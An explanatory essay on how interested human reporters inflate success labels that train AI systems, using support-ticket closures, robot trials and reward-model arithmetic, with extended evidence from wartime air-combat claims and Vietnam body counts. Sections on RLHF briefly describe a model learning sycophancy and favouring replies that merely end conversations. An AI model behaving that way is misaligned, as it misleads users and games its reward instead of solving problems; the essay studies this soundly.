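# Training on self-reported success: how interested reporters inflate reward signals

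## How a report of success becomes a training signal

A system that learns by trial and error needs a record of which attempts worked. The rules of chess determine who won, but in most practical work a person judges the outcome. A customer rates an answer, a support operator closes a ticket, or an engineer marks a robot's trial as a success. An *outcome label* is a recorded judgment that an attempt succeeded or failed, which developers use as training data. The people who supply these labels often gain by reporting success. The operator may have a target for closed tickets, and the engineer may want the robot to look good. Anyone in that position is an *interested reporter*, even if they report sincerely.

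When interested reporters record failures as successes, the system trains on data that overstate how often attempts succeeded. The size of the overstatement is usually hard to measure because the reporters hold the only record. Air combat in the 1940s is a rare exception, so much of the evidence on this question comes from it. Pilots claimed victories, headquarters added up the claims, and after the war the enemy's own loss records became available for comparison.

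### From event to label

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant built on a language model and supervised by human operators. A customer asks what has happened to a refund. The assistant replies that the shop sent the money on Monday and that banks can take five days. The customer doesn't reply. An hour later an operator, who has forty other tickets open, marks the ticket "solved".

The operator did not see whether the money arrived, which is the outcome that matters. The operator saw a polite answer followed by silence, which could mean that the customer was satisfied or that they gave up and phoned the bank. Support companies' definitions of a resolution reflect this uncertainty. *Autonomous Resolution*, a help page from the support software company Intercom, distinguishes a "hard" resolution, which usually requires the customer to confirm that the problem is gone, from a "soft"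 one, which requires only that the customer leave without asking for more help.

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) ran a live trial of a support agent for a referral programme. The agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, though the paper warns that closure does not necessarily mean resolution. The rate of repeat contact within 48 hours was 28.9%. Some of those customers will have had a new question, so this rate does not measure false closures. The older bot did worse on both measures (63.3% and 34.1%), which suggests that the new agent's extra closures were not simply customers giving up, something the closure rate alone could not have shown.

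Next, someone accepts or rejects the operator's mark. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 support staff at Airbnb annotate more than 5,000 cases during their normal work. The system showed them two draft replies, and they recorded which was better, whether they had used it and why. Human experts and a language model then reviewed the annotations, and an automatic filter removed 34.5% of the examples before the team retrained the model that writes replies. The review looked for conflicts between an annotation and the conversation it described, so it could catch someone who praised one draft and sent the other. But it would miss someone who misjudged whether the customer's problem was solved, because the reviewers were working from the same conversation.

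A mark that survives is typically stored as a 1 or a 0, and any doubt the operator had is lost. This rounding can lower or raise the reward. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), a set of recorded robot trials, grades 106 trials "suboptimal" and gives them a reward of 0, the same as its 2,288 outright failures. A shop that stores "probably fine" as "solved" raises the reward instead.

### From label to policy

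The *reward* is a number that scores what the learner did. The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing what to do, and training changes it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both with a thermostat. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and its policy is the rule for turning the heater on or off at each temperature. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many trials, reinforcement learning makes the choices that brought in more reward more frequent.

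The thermostat gets its reward from a thermometer, but the shop has no instrument for measuring whether a problem is solved, so it uses the operator's label, which is 1 for "solved" and 0 for anything else. Robot developers do much the same. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, labels each attempt at folding laundry or making espresso as a success or a failure. The robot loses a point for every time step, and failure adds a large penalty at the end. A second network learns to predict the total reward remaining at any moment, and the policy learns to favour actions that turned out better than predicted. Since the final penalty counts towards the total at every earlier moment, one wrong label shifts the training target for the entire attempt.

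*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that operators use a *reward model* because they cannot read every reply that a language model produces in training. A reward model learns from human judgments to predict how good an output is, and its score then trains the language model. Many reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two replies. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that they can also learn from labels on single replies. A "solved" mark is one such label.

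What such a model learns follows from its arithmetic. Write *y* = 1 for a ticket marked solved and *y* = 0 for one that was not, and let *p* be the model's predicted probability of a "solved" mark. Training makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

−[ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ]

If operators mark a fraction *q* of similar tickets as solved, and the reward model predicts that mark with probability *p*, the average loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = *q*. A well-fitted reward model therefore reproduces the rate at which operators *mark* such tickets solved. If the assistant solves 60% of them and the operators mark 75% as solved, the model converges on 75%, and more data of the same kind brings it closer to that figure.

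*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, means training a policy to score well on human judgments or on a reward model fitted to them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the final step plainly: the language model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Developers usually add a brake. In the standard form that Lambert gives, the policy π maximises

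E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where *r* is now the reward model's score for reply *y* to prompt *x*, D measures how far the policy has moved from the model π₀ it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The brake limits how hard the policy can chase the score, but it contains no information about which labels were false. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, a talk from a course on the method, describes the learned reward as at best correlated with quality. In the shop, training pushes the assistant towards replies after which operators mark tickets solved. Many of those replies solve the problem. Some merely end the conversation.

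### Error, inflation and lying

An operator may wrongly mark the refund ticket "solved" for several reasons. The operator may click on the wrong row, which is *random error*, a mistake unrelated to what the operator wants to be true. Or the operator may have a habit, such as treating silence as success, that produces far more false "solved" marks than false "unsolved" ones across many labels. This is *systematic inflation*. Or the operator may have read the bank's rejection notice and marked the ticket solved anyway, which is *lying*.

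Labels can be inflated even when the reporter doesn't know they are wrong. Lying is one cause, but hope, a poor view of the event, and a form with no box for "don't know" also inflate labels. The same labels produce the same reward model whatever the cause. The remedy depends on the cause, since a penalty for lying will not change the marks of an operator who believes they are correct.

An air battle over London on 15 September 1940 shows how far sincere reports can overstate success. *Citizen Airman 2*, a Royal Air Force Museum article (Devitt, 2020), describes a first raid in which more than 250 British fighters met 25 German bombers and their escort. One bomber, a Dornier, came down in central London, and nine pilots from five squadrons claimed it. Their intelligence officers allowed every claim, and headquarters logged nine victories. With so many fighters after so few bombers, several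 pilots could fire at the same aircraft, see it fall and honestly report a kill. Ray Holmes, a sergeant who rammed the Dornier after running out of ammunition, did not know that its surviving crew had already baled out after another squadron's attack. The pilots were still interested reporters, because a victory brought credit to the pilot and the squadron.

### Three measures of overstatement

Measuring inflation requires an *independent record*, meaning evidence of the outcome that the reporter did not produce. For the shop, this might be the bank's confirmation of the refund. With such a record, inflation can be measured in three ways, each suited to a different question.

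The *overclaim ratio* is the number of successes claimed divided by the number in the independent record. The *false-positive rate* is the share of real failures that reporters call successes. The *false-negative rate* is the share of real successes that they call failures. When each attempt gets exactly one label, a formula connects them:

overclaim ratio = (1 − false-negative rate) + false-positive rate × (real failures ÷ real successes)

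Because of the last term, the ratio depends on how hard the work is as well as on how people report. Here are three invented queues of 1,000 tickets each.

| Queue | Really solved | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Marked solved | Overclaim ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 30% | 10% | 660 | 1.1 |
| Hard | 100 | 30% | 10% | 360 | 3.6 |
| Easy, stricter operators | 600 | 30% | 20% | 600 | 1.0 |

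Operators on the easy and hard queues have identical reporting habits, but the queues have very different ratios of reported to actual successes. The queue with stricter operators has a ratio of 1.0 despite 240 wrong labels, because its 120 false successes offset 120 missed ones. A learner trains on individual labels, so the wrong ones still affect training even when the totals match.

When successes are rare, unbiased mistakes can produce a high ratio of reported to real successes. If 2,000 attacks bring down 100 aircraft, and pilots misjudge 5% of successes and 5% of failures, they report 95 of the real victories and another 95 that never happened, for a ratio of 1.9. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of wishful thinking, and even weaker evidence of lying.

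The British claimed 183 victories on 15 September, while German records show 56 losses, an overclaim ratio of about 3.3. At most 56 of the claims can each match a separate lost aircraft, so at least 127 of them, or 69%, are surplus. That 69% is a share of the claims. Calculating the false-positive rate would require the number of failed attacks, which nobody counted. If 400 attacks failed, the 127 surplus claims would give a rate of about 32%, and if 2,000 failed, about 6%. The false-negative rate can't be calculated either, because we can't tell from the totals which of the 56 losses a pilot had claimed.

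A ratio can be calculated from two totals, but error rates require somebody to check individual reports, including reports of failure, against what really happened. A subset of reports checked this way, ideally chosen at random, is a *verified sample*. It can also be used to test whether the error rates vary with what the learner did. Inflation is *uniform* if the rates are the same for every action the learner could take, and *differential* if the overstatement is larger for some actions than for others, which can make a worse action look better. An operator who accepts confident replies more readily than hesitant ones inflates differentially. So does a rater who favours agreement with the user's stated beliefs, a bias that Lambert lists among those to watch for in preference data. The model can pick up the same habit, called *sycophancy*, of telling people what they want to hear at the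 expense of accuracy.

### What combat claims can and cannot stand in for

Combat claims are useful because they can be checked against an independent record. German units logged their losses for their own purposes, the British could not alter those logs during the fighting, and the claims were written down before the logs became available. Few workplaces have a comparable record, and a shop, for example, rarely learns what happened to a customer who left without complaining.

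Combat is also unusually chaotic, so it is probably a poor guide to work whose results are easy to see. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to steer an endoscope, a thin flexible camera. The robot's operator decided whether each trial had succeeded, and those decisions were used to train later versions. On the test bench, success meant that the tip passed through a hole. Independent reviewers watched the videos and agreed with the recorded outcome in all 546 scored trials. This is a single study, and the operator knew the trials were being filmed, but it found no measurable inflation by a reporter with a stake in the result when there was little room for doubt. The outcome of a support ticket is harder to judge than whether the tip passed through a hole and easier to judge than what happened in a dogfight, though it is probably closer to the dogfight when the customer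 has stopped replying.

The size of wartime overclaiming does not carry over to AI feedback, even where its causes do. Nine pilots can each claim the same aircraft and add nine to the total, but a ticket normally gets only one mark. If an assistant solves 60% of its tickets and an operator marks them all solved, the ratio of claimed to actual successes is only 1.67. With one label per attempt, a ratio of 3.3 would require that fewer than about 31% of attempts succeed.

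Finally, a pilot who claims a victory is reporting on his own shooting, while an operator who grades an assistant's reply is judging work that isn't their own and may have no pride invested in it. An operator who fears being replaced might even mark real successes as failures. The pilot's position does recur in customer support when a company's software handles a conversation and then determines whether the issue was resolved. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a marketing page for a support agent, calls this an inherent conflict of interest, especially where the same figure determines the bill. Fin has its own scoring method to sell, but the point about billing holds regardless, because a vendor paid per resolution earns money on every conversation wrongly marked as solved.

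## How far combat claims exceeded enemy losses

The table compares claims with enemy losses in the same fighting for various forces and weapons, mostly from the Second World War. Where it gives a range, the evidence is unclear about the losses or who caused them.

| Who claimed, and when | Claimed | Enemy losses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Air Force (RAF), Battle of Britain, July–October 1940 | 2,692 aircraft | 1,733 | 1.6 |
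| RAF, first four weeks of that battle | 188 aircraft | 192 | 1.0 |
| British defences, 15 September 1940 | 185 aircraft | 56 | 3.3 |
| The "Big Wing" alone, same day | 52 aircraft | 7 | 7.4 |
| German air force, same day | 77 fighters | 28 | 2.8 |
| German air force, 12–19 August 1940 | 644 aircraft | 141 | 4.6 |
| RAF over occupied Europe, June–December 1941 | 711 fighters | about 103 | 6.9 |
| American bomber gunners, 17 August 1943 | 288 fighters | 21–46 | 6–14 |
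| American P-47 escort fighters, same day | 19 fighters | 21 | 0.9 |
| US Navy and Marine fighters, Rabaul, January 1944 | 393 fighters | 73 | 5.4 |
| Japanese fighters at Rabaul, their record day | 79 aircraft | 6 | 13 |
| German fighters, Narva, February 1944 | 39 aircraft | 24–29 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Soviet fighters, Narva, February 1944 | 85 aircraft | 5–10 | 8.5–17 |
| American submarines, 1941–45 | about 4,000 ships | 1,314 | 3 |
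| NATO aircraft, Kosovo, 1999 | 93 tanks | 14 | 6.6 |

### The Battle of Britain

Between July and October 1940 the Luftwaffe tried to defeat the RAF over England. In his despatch on the battle (The London Gazette, 1946), Sir Hugh Dowding, who commanded the British fighters, admitted that his figures for German losses could not be exact. He knew that pilots overstated their victories, and that two sometimes fired at the same aircraft without realising it. But he had counted only victories listed as certain, and some aircraft listed as "probably destroyed" or "damaged" must also have failed to get home. He expected these errors to balance, and thought the totals "perhaps not far out".

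German records showed that the RAF had overstated German losses in the Battle of Britain. The Air Secretary, Philip Noel-Baker, gave Parliament the figures in May 1947 (Hansard, *Battle of Britain Enemy Losses*). The RAF had claimed 2,692 aircraft destroyed, while the Germans had recorded 1,733 destroyed and another 643 damaged. The RAF had therefore claimed 959 more aircraft than the Germans recorded as destroyed, or about 1.6 claims for each loss.

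The ratio of claims to losses varied widely around that average over the four months. In the opening weeks the RAF claimed 188 aircraft and the Germans lost 192. In the three phases of heavy fighting that followed, claims were 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9 times the losses. In October claims were again too low, with 260 aircraft claimed and 325 lost. (The October losses may be a misprint, because the figures for the five phases add up to 1,760, not the stated total of 1,733. If the total is right, October's losses were 298, which is still more than the RAF claimed.) Noel-Baker told the House that the estimates ran high when very large forces fought for days without a break.

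On 15 September the ratio was twice the average. Alfred Price, a historian of the air war, writes that the defenders first claimed 175 aircraft and raised the figure to 185 a couple of days later, slightly above Devitt's 183. Price found at least fifteen bombers that more than one pilot had claimed, including the Dornier that nine claimed.

Overclaiming also varied within the British force. Five squadrons from Duxford, north of London, flew together as a "Big Wing" of more than fifty fighters and claimed 52 aircraft that day, almost as many as the Luftwaffe lost to the whole British force. Price could confirm five of these, plus two that the wing shared with other squadrons. Seven victories from 52 claims gives a ratio of 7.4, which is probably too high, because some of the claims he could not match to a wreck may have been true. If the wing did have seven victories, the rest of the force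 had 49 from 133 claims, a ratio of 2.7. Both groups fought the same enemy on the same day, and their claims are checked against the same German records.

German pilots overclaimed too. Price counts 77 claims on 15 September against 28 British fighters lost, a ratio of 2.8. Cox, in *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence*, lists German claims and British losses for seven days in August and September, with daily ratios from 2.2 to 4.4. For 12 to 19 August, German intelligence put British losses at 644 aircraft, but the actual number was 141.

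Totals for the whole battle are less certain. Military Wiki, a volunteer encyclopedia, lists 3,058 German claims and 915 British fighters lost, or 3.3 claims per loss. A contributor to *Battle of Britain Claims for Victories*, an aviation forum thread, counts 1,140 British fighters written off, which would lower the ratio to 2.7. By either count, the Germans overclaimed more than the British across the battle, although they overclaimed less on 15 September.

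The RAF's ratio of claims to enemy losses rose when it went on the offensive. In the second half of 1941 its fighters fought over occupied Europe, where, as Cox notes, claims were far harder to verify. They claimed 711 German fighters, while the two German fighter wings that did most of the fighting against them lost about 103. Other German units also lost some aircraft, so the true ratio was somewhat below 6.9, but still several times the RAF's ratio over England a year earlier.

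### Bomber gunners and their escorts

American heavy bombers flew in tight formations and defended themselves with machine guns, so dozens of gunners could fire at one attacking fighter. On 17 August 1943, 346 bombers attacked Regensburg and Schweinfurt, and 60 did not come back. Their gunners claimed to have destroyed 288 German fighters. *Eighth USAAF Ordeal and Triumph II* (2015), a blog history of the campaign, puts German losses at 46 fighters, with 34 shot down and 12 damaged beyond repair.

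The American Air Museum's *VIII Bomber Command 84* gives almost the same total but divides it differently: 21 fighters lost to the gunners, 21 to Allied fighters and 5 in accidents on take-off and landing. The sources therefore disagree mainly about who shot down what. The gunners' ratio of claims to losses is 6.3 if they are credited with all 46 fighters and 13.7 if they are credited with 21. The lower ratio is certainly too low, since Allied fighters also shot some down. The higher one depends on German staff having correctly identified whose bullets hit each aircraft, which must often have been a guess.

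The escort fighters' claims were much closer to the record. According to the American Air Museum's *VIII Fighter Command FO-106 BOMBER ESCORT*, American P-47 pilots claimed 19 aircraft that day, against the 21 losses that German records attribute to fighters. British Spitfires escorting the bombers claimed about seven more. The combined claims were roughly 1.2 times the recorded losses to fighters, which is still remarkably accurate for an air battle of that size.

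When the bombers returned to Schweinfurt on 14 October, the gunners claimed 186 fighters. The Germans lost 43, including 12 written off. Claims had fallen by a third since August, while German losses had barely changed. *Eighth USAAF Ordeal and Triumph II* treats the gunners' claims as a measure of how often and how fiercely the Germans attacked, and as no guide to German losses. These two raids fit that reading, but two raids are not many.

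The same history describes the American fighters' claims as many times more accurate than the bombers', because each fighter carried a camera that filmed its bullets striking. But its figures for a raid on Berlin on 6 March 1944 suggest that the fighters overclaimed too. The escorts claimed 82 aircraft, while the war diary of the main German fighter command in the battle lists 18 destroyed and 39 damaged by more than 60 percent. Even if the escorts hit all 57 and the bombers' gunners hit none, the escorts claimed 1.4 aircraft for each one listed. Units outside that command may also have had losses, which would lower the ratio.

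### The Pacific and the Eastern Front

Claims from the Pacific were often more inflated. The aviation historian Barrett Tillman (2014) compared American claims around Rabaul, the main Japanese base in the South Pacific, with Japanese naval records. In the second half of December 1943, Navy and Marine pilots claimed 88 fighters and the Japanese recorded 25 lost, a ratio of 3.5. In January they claimed 393, against 73 losses in the Japanese figures, a ratio of 5.4. The same services were fighting over the same base in both periods.

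Japanese claims were even less accurate. On their record day, the pilots at Rabaul claimed 79 victories, plus probables. American records show five aircraft missing and one damaged beyond repair. Some claims were plainly impossible. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, Japanese pilots claimed more than 40 American fighters from a defending squadron that had sent up 25 and lost 15.

Christopher Lawrence, a military historian, argues in a comment that some air forces exaggerated a good deal while others were fairly precise. Beneath Lawrence's *So did Kozhedub shoot down 62, 64 or 66 planes?*, a reader posted the results of research on the Eastern Front fighting around Narva, Estonia, in February 1944. The reader sorted the claims into true, possibly true and untrue. Between 26% and 38% of the 39 German claims were false, compared with between 88% and 94% of the 85 Soviet claims.

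The accuracy of the German claims also varied by target. All three claims for Pe-2 bombers were true, as were at least 12 of the 14 for Il-2 ground-attack aircraft. But of the 22 claims for fighters, only 9 were certainly true and another 4 possibly true. These numbers are small and come from a website comment, so they need more checking than a published history would. Another reader warned that Soviet summary reports concealed many losses. If so, some of the German claims that look false were correct.

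Christopher Shores, who spent more than forty years matching claims to losses, writes in *Chris Shores on AVG combat claims* that every air force overclaimed, on every front. He found that in fights between fighters, the ratio of claims to losses rose rapidly with the number of aircraft and units involved. Some German and Finnish units were usually considerably more accurate than most. But in August 1942, one Finnish squadron claimed 16 Soviet aircraft in a fight in which the Soviets lost six.

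### Ships, missiles and vehicles

Submarine crews overclaimed, as aircrews did. American submarine crews in the Pacific claimed, by the usual estimate, about 4,000 Japanese ships totalling 10 million tons. After the war, the Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee went through Japanese records and, in *Japanese Naval and Merchant Shipping Losses During World War II by All Causes* (1947), credited the submarines with 1,314 ships totalling 5.3 million tons. The crews had therefore claimed about 3 times as many ships and 1.9 times as much tonnage as the committee credited. Part of the difference comes from the committee's rules, which left out merchant ships under 500 tons even if a submarine had sunk them.

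In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO aircraft attacked Serbian forces from high altitude. That September, NATO reported successful strikes on 93 tanks, 153 armoured carriers and 389 guns and mortars. *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (2000), by John Barry and Evan Thomas in Newsweek, reported that a US Air Force team searching the ground had found 14 destroyed tanks, 18 carriers and 20 guns. The ratios of reported strikes to wrecks found are 6.6 for tanks, 8.5 for carriers and 19 for guns. These ratios are probably too high, because Serbian troops could tow wrecks away before the team arrived, and a vehicle that was hit might be back in use within days.

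A low count of confirmed successes can also reflect missing evidence. During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot missiles had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles they had engaged, or 98%. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found strong proof of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements. The auditors also found that nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether the other Patriots had missed. The elevenfold gap between 98% and 9% is therefore not a reliable measure of overclaiming, and the true ratio is unknown.

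### What can distort a ratio

The ratio of British claims to German losses in 1940 depends heavily on which record of losses is used. Here are the 2,692 claims divided by four counts of German losses.

| What counts as a German loss | Aircraft | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Losses the German High Command admitted at the time | 896 | 3.0 |
| Operational write-offs attributed to enemy action | 1,385 | 1.9 |
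| Aircraft destroyed, in German internal records | 1,733 | 1.6 |
| Aircraft destroyed or damaged, in the same records | 2,376 | 1.1 |

The top figure comes from wartime communiqués, which Hansard prints beside the internal records. In these communiqués, the German High Command admitted to only about half its losses. It was an interested reporter too, because it gained by reporting few losses, and anyone who used its announcements as the independent record would have doubled the apparent British error.

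The bottom figure counts every damaged aircraft as a success, which is too lenient because pilots were claiming aircraft destroyed. Under the rules that the Air Secretary described in Hansard (1940), an aircraft was "certainly destroyed" only if someone had seen it hit the ground or sea, break up in the air or go down in flames. A bomber that returned damaged and flew again the next week does not qualify. It is harder to classify aircraft that returned but were scrapped. Three German aircraft did so on 15 September, and counting them raises the day's losses from 56 to 59. *Appendix XXIV*, from the British official history, gives 60. The ratio of claims to losses falls only from 3.3 to 3.1. The choice matters more for the bomber gunners in August 1943, where including aircraft beyond repair lowers the ratio from 8.5 to 6.3.

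Total losses include aircraft that crashed in fog, ran out of fuel or collided on runways, so comparing claims with total losses understates how much pilots overclaimed. *Luftwaffe Losses in the Battle of Britain*, a set of tables drawn from the book *The Narrow Margin*, shows 113 German bombers destroyed in July 1940, only 76 of them by enemy action. If British pilots had claimed exactly 113 bombers that month, their claims would have matched total losses even though about a third were false.

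This affects how to interpret the quiet phases, when British claims matched or fell below German losses. Noel-Baker's total of 1,733 probably includes many accidents, because it is much closer to the forum contributor's count of all operational write-offs (1,789) than to the count of those attributed to enemy action (1,385). The pilots of July may have overclaimed a little, with German accidents raising the loss total enough to hide it. The accuracy of claims in the opening weeks is good evidence that overclaiming was small, but not that it was absent.

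Records can also be incomplete. In October 1940, British intelligence officers compared the defences' claims since 8 August with the German losses they could identify from wreckage and intercepted radio signals. Cox recounts that they had 2,091 claims and 837 identified losses, a ratio of 2.5. The Germans had actually lost about 1,300 aircraft, so the true ratio was 1.6. More than a third of the gap between claims and identified losses was real losses that the officers could not detect, because many of the aircraft had fallen into the sea.

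Finally, the two totals have to cover the same dates, places, forces and weapons. The forum's count of 1,385 starts on 1 July, nine days before the claims do, so the ratio of 1.9 is slightly too low. On the raid of 6 March 1944, German fighter units claimed 95 bombers as definitely destroyed and the Americans lost 69, for a ratio of 1.4. But anti-aircraft guns brought down about a third of the 69, and the ratio of the fighters' claims to the remaining 46 losses was 2.1.

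A ratio of claimed to actual losses cannot be calculated when the actual loss was zero. By 17 August 1940, German intelligence believed that its bombers had permanently destroyed eleven British airfields, but Cox found that every RAF airfield was fully operational that day. Lists of ratios, including the table above, leave out cases like this and so omit some of the worst overclaiming.

### Whether one discount would have fitted

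Officers in the Second World War often halved the claims they received. The results were tolerable on average but much too low or too high for particular weeks and weapons. For the Battle of Britain as a whole, halving gives 1,346 German aircraft lost, about a fifth too few. For the first four weeks it gives 94, but the Germans lost 192. For 15 September it gives about 93, but they lost 56. For the bomber gunners over Schweinfurt and Regensburg it gives 144, at least three times the real number.

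A separate discount for each air force would have done little better. The RAF's ratio of claims to enemy losses was about 1 in July 1940, over 3 on one day in September and close to 7 the following year. On a single August day, American escorts' claims were roughly accurate, while gunners' claims were at least six times too high. In these cases, ratios tended to be higher where many people were shooting at the same targets or where the wreckage fell out of reach. But these conditions often occurred together, and historians have written most about the worst overclaiming, so the cases cannot show how much each condition contributed.

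A discount that gives the right total can still credit the wrong people. Dividing every British claim on 15 September by 3.3 gives the correct total of 56 German losses, but it credits the Big Wing with 16 victories, more than twice the number Price could confirm, and everyone else with 40, when they had about 49. Dividing all claims by the same number leaves the wing with the 28% share of the day's victories that it claimed, although its confirmed victories were only about an eighth of the total.

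## Why reporters overstate success

The Big Wing's pilots claimed to have shot down 52 aircraft on 15 September 1940, but the true number was probably about seven. They could have overcounted this much without lying. They saw only part of each fight and often did not know that another pilot was firing at the same aircraft. They also had reasons to want a high score, and the officers who added up the claims had little time to question them.

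### Partial sight

A fighter pilot fired for a few seconds, broke away and looked back if he could. Often he saw a bomber trailing smoke and dropping out of formation. Price records that nine damaged Dorniers fell out of the midday formation as it turned for home. British fighters finished off five, and the other four escaped into cloud. Claiming every bomber that dropped back as destroyed would therefore have been wrong four times in nine. One Dornier from the raid flew home on a single engine with more than 200 bullet hits and crash-landed.

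That afternoon Roderich Cescotti, a German bomber pilot, watched a Spitfire roll onto its back and go down trailing black smoke. It crashed near Maidstone with its pilot still in the cockpit. But cloud had been building over southern England all day, and if the Spitfire had levelled out inside it and flown home, Cescotti might have seen the same thing.

Pilots also misread the causes of what they saw. Two groups of Dorniers reached London in the afternoon but turned back without bombing because cloud hid the docks, their target. Three Hurricane squadrons were attacking that part of the raid at the time, and the British pilots were convinced that they had frightened the Germans off, though the Dorniers had lost only one aircraft.

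Three German aircraft came back that day damaged beyond repair, and another 23 had severe damage. If the defenders had claimed each of these and each of the 56 aircraft lost once, they would have claimed 82, or about 1.5 for each aircraft lost; they actually claimed 185. Some pilots may have claimed aircraft they had barely hit, but much of the remaining gap probably came from several pilots claiming the same one.

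### Double counting

One Dornier, which fell beside Victoria Station, was counted nine times in the day's total. Price could trace all nine claims to that wreck because no other bomber crashed within 20 miles of central London during the midday raid. No claim looked odd by itself, and the duplication became visible only at group headquarters. Devitt explains that two officers there had to collate everything submitted by seven o'clock in time for the BBC's nine o'clock news.

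Surplus claims of this kind multiply as more attackers go after each target. Suppose that every attack on a bomber has a probability *k* of doing enough damage to bring it down. Suppose also that pilots judge their own shooting perfectly, and claim a bomber only when their fire alone would have been fatal. With *n* attackers, the expected number of claims is *nk*. But the bomber can fall only once, and the probability that it falls is 1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ. With *k* at one in five:

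| Attackers per bomber | Expected claims | Expected losses | Overclaim ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.99 | 4.0 |

These imaginary pilots are better judges than any real ones, and they still overclaim fourfold when twenty of them attack the same bomber.

How attackers bunch matters more than their average number. About 250 fighters met 25 bombers at midday, or ten for each, and six bombers fell. If the fighters had spread evenly across the bombers, *k* would have to be about 2.7% to produce six losses, and the ratio would be only 1.1. But pilots went for stragglers, such as the Victoria Dornier, which had dropped half a mile behind the others when several fighters closed in on it. Price also found four occasions when the Big Wing fired at aircraft already going down.

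The 185 claims average 2.3 for each of the 82 aircraft lost or badly damaged, which is not many given that one aircraft alone drew nine claims that day. The total for 15 September could therefore have been reached without anyone inventing a victory, though some victories may have been invented.

### Reward

Victories brought pilots fame. After ramming the Dornier, Ray Holmes met the King and Queen, gave an interview to the BBC and received more than 130 letters from the public. Units had a stake too. The Big Wing was still on trial as a tactic, and a high score would help justify it. But it was the largest formation in the sky, so it is unclear from its 52 claims how much of the overclaiming came from ambition and how much from crowding.

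The American war in Vietnam is a better case, because officers later admitted to making figures up. The historian Edwin Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers* that American commanders could not measure progress by captured cities and hoped instead to kill enemy troops faster than the enemy could replace them. Their main evidence was the *body count*, the number of enemy dead that troops reported finding on the battlefield. The headquarters in Saigon (MACV) pressed unit commanders for high counts, and officers who reported low ones hurt their chances of promotion.

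Officers commonly responded by inventing numbers or counting civilians caught in the crossfire as enemy soldiers. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces against Iraq, described radio calls asking for the body count after a battle. When he said he didn't know it, the caller replied, "Well, make one up. We have to report a body count." Eventually he would say 250 to end the conversation.

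In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned political scientist, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Jones (2026) reports that 64% replied, and that 61% of those called the body counts "often inflated". One general, quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their commands. This testimony is fairly credible because it embarrasses the institution the generals had served. But the generals were mostly describing what other officers did, and their answers don't show how much the counts were inflated.

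The best evidence for the size of the error comes from captured enemy records. Thayer (1975), in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*, collects studies by Pentagon analysts who used account books, strength returns and medical reports to calculate what share of each unit died per month. They multiplied that share by estimates of enemy strength. In January 1968 they put the number of enemy killed in action for 1965–67 at 127,400. The body count was 179,100, or 1.4 times as high. The analysts suggested that soldiers had counted some bodies twice, made other mistakes, or included civilians whom the communists had forced to carry supplies.

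That October they raised the ratio to about 2. The January study had left out documents that recorded no deaths, which made the enemy's death rate look too high. The new study included them, but it had only 12 documents on guerrilla deaths, and any error in the estimates of enemy strength directly affects the result.

Other writers think the total body count was nearly right. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the counts were off by no more than 15 or 20 percent, partly because more of the counted deaths came from artillery and bombing than from infantry patrols, and officers assessed those strikes more cautiously. Moïse points out that troops could seldom inspect the places that shells and bombs had hit, and he thinks the many dead they missed at least roughly balanced the false reports.

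Part of this disagreement is about which deaths to include. The January study also estimated that 5,700 enemy soldiers died of wounds in hospital and 20,000 of disease, though the analysts had little confidence in the second figure. Adding both gives about 153,000 dead, and the body count exceeds that by only 17%. The October figures leave a much wider gap. But deaths from disease do not make false reports of bodies true. The total could be nearly right even if a great many of the individual reports, which were what earned promotions, were false.

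Rewarding body counts may have changed what soldiers did as well as what they reported. Deborah Nelson, who reviewed the Army's war-crimes files, lists the body count among the policies that led to atrocities.

### Aggregation

Adding up reports cancels much of the random error in them, but not errors in the same direction. Suppose 100 units report body counts to one headquarters. If each count is off by ten, too high or too low at random, the total will typically be off by about 100. If every unit adds ten, the total will be 1,000 too high. If five successive headquarters then each add 10% before passing the total on, it rises by a further 61%.

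How much each level added in Vietnam is unclear, but officers described the pressure in detail. The US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970), ordered by the Army's chief of staff, drew on questionnaires from 415 officers and called inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army". It listed the body count, aircraft readiness and the rate of absence without leave among the measures on which reported achievements exceeded real ones.

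The study describes a loop in which commanders who want early promotion pass only good news upwards. Their superiors, who no longer know what is happening, demand perfect results and rely more on statistics, which makes bad news still riskier to send. One captain said officers hid the poor condition of their equipment because they and the superiors who rated them held their posts so briefly that a single bad report could hurt. A superior in that position gains little by correcting an inflated figure. According to Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, young officers told the same inquiry that they had received quotas and orders to go out and recount until they had enough bodies.

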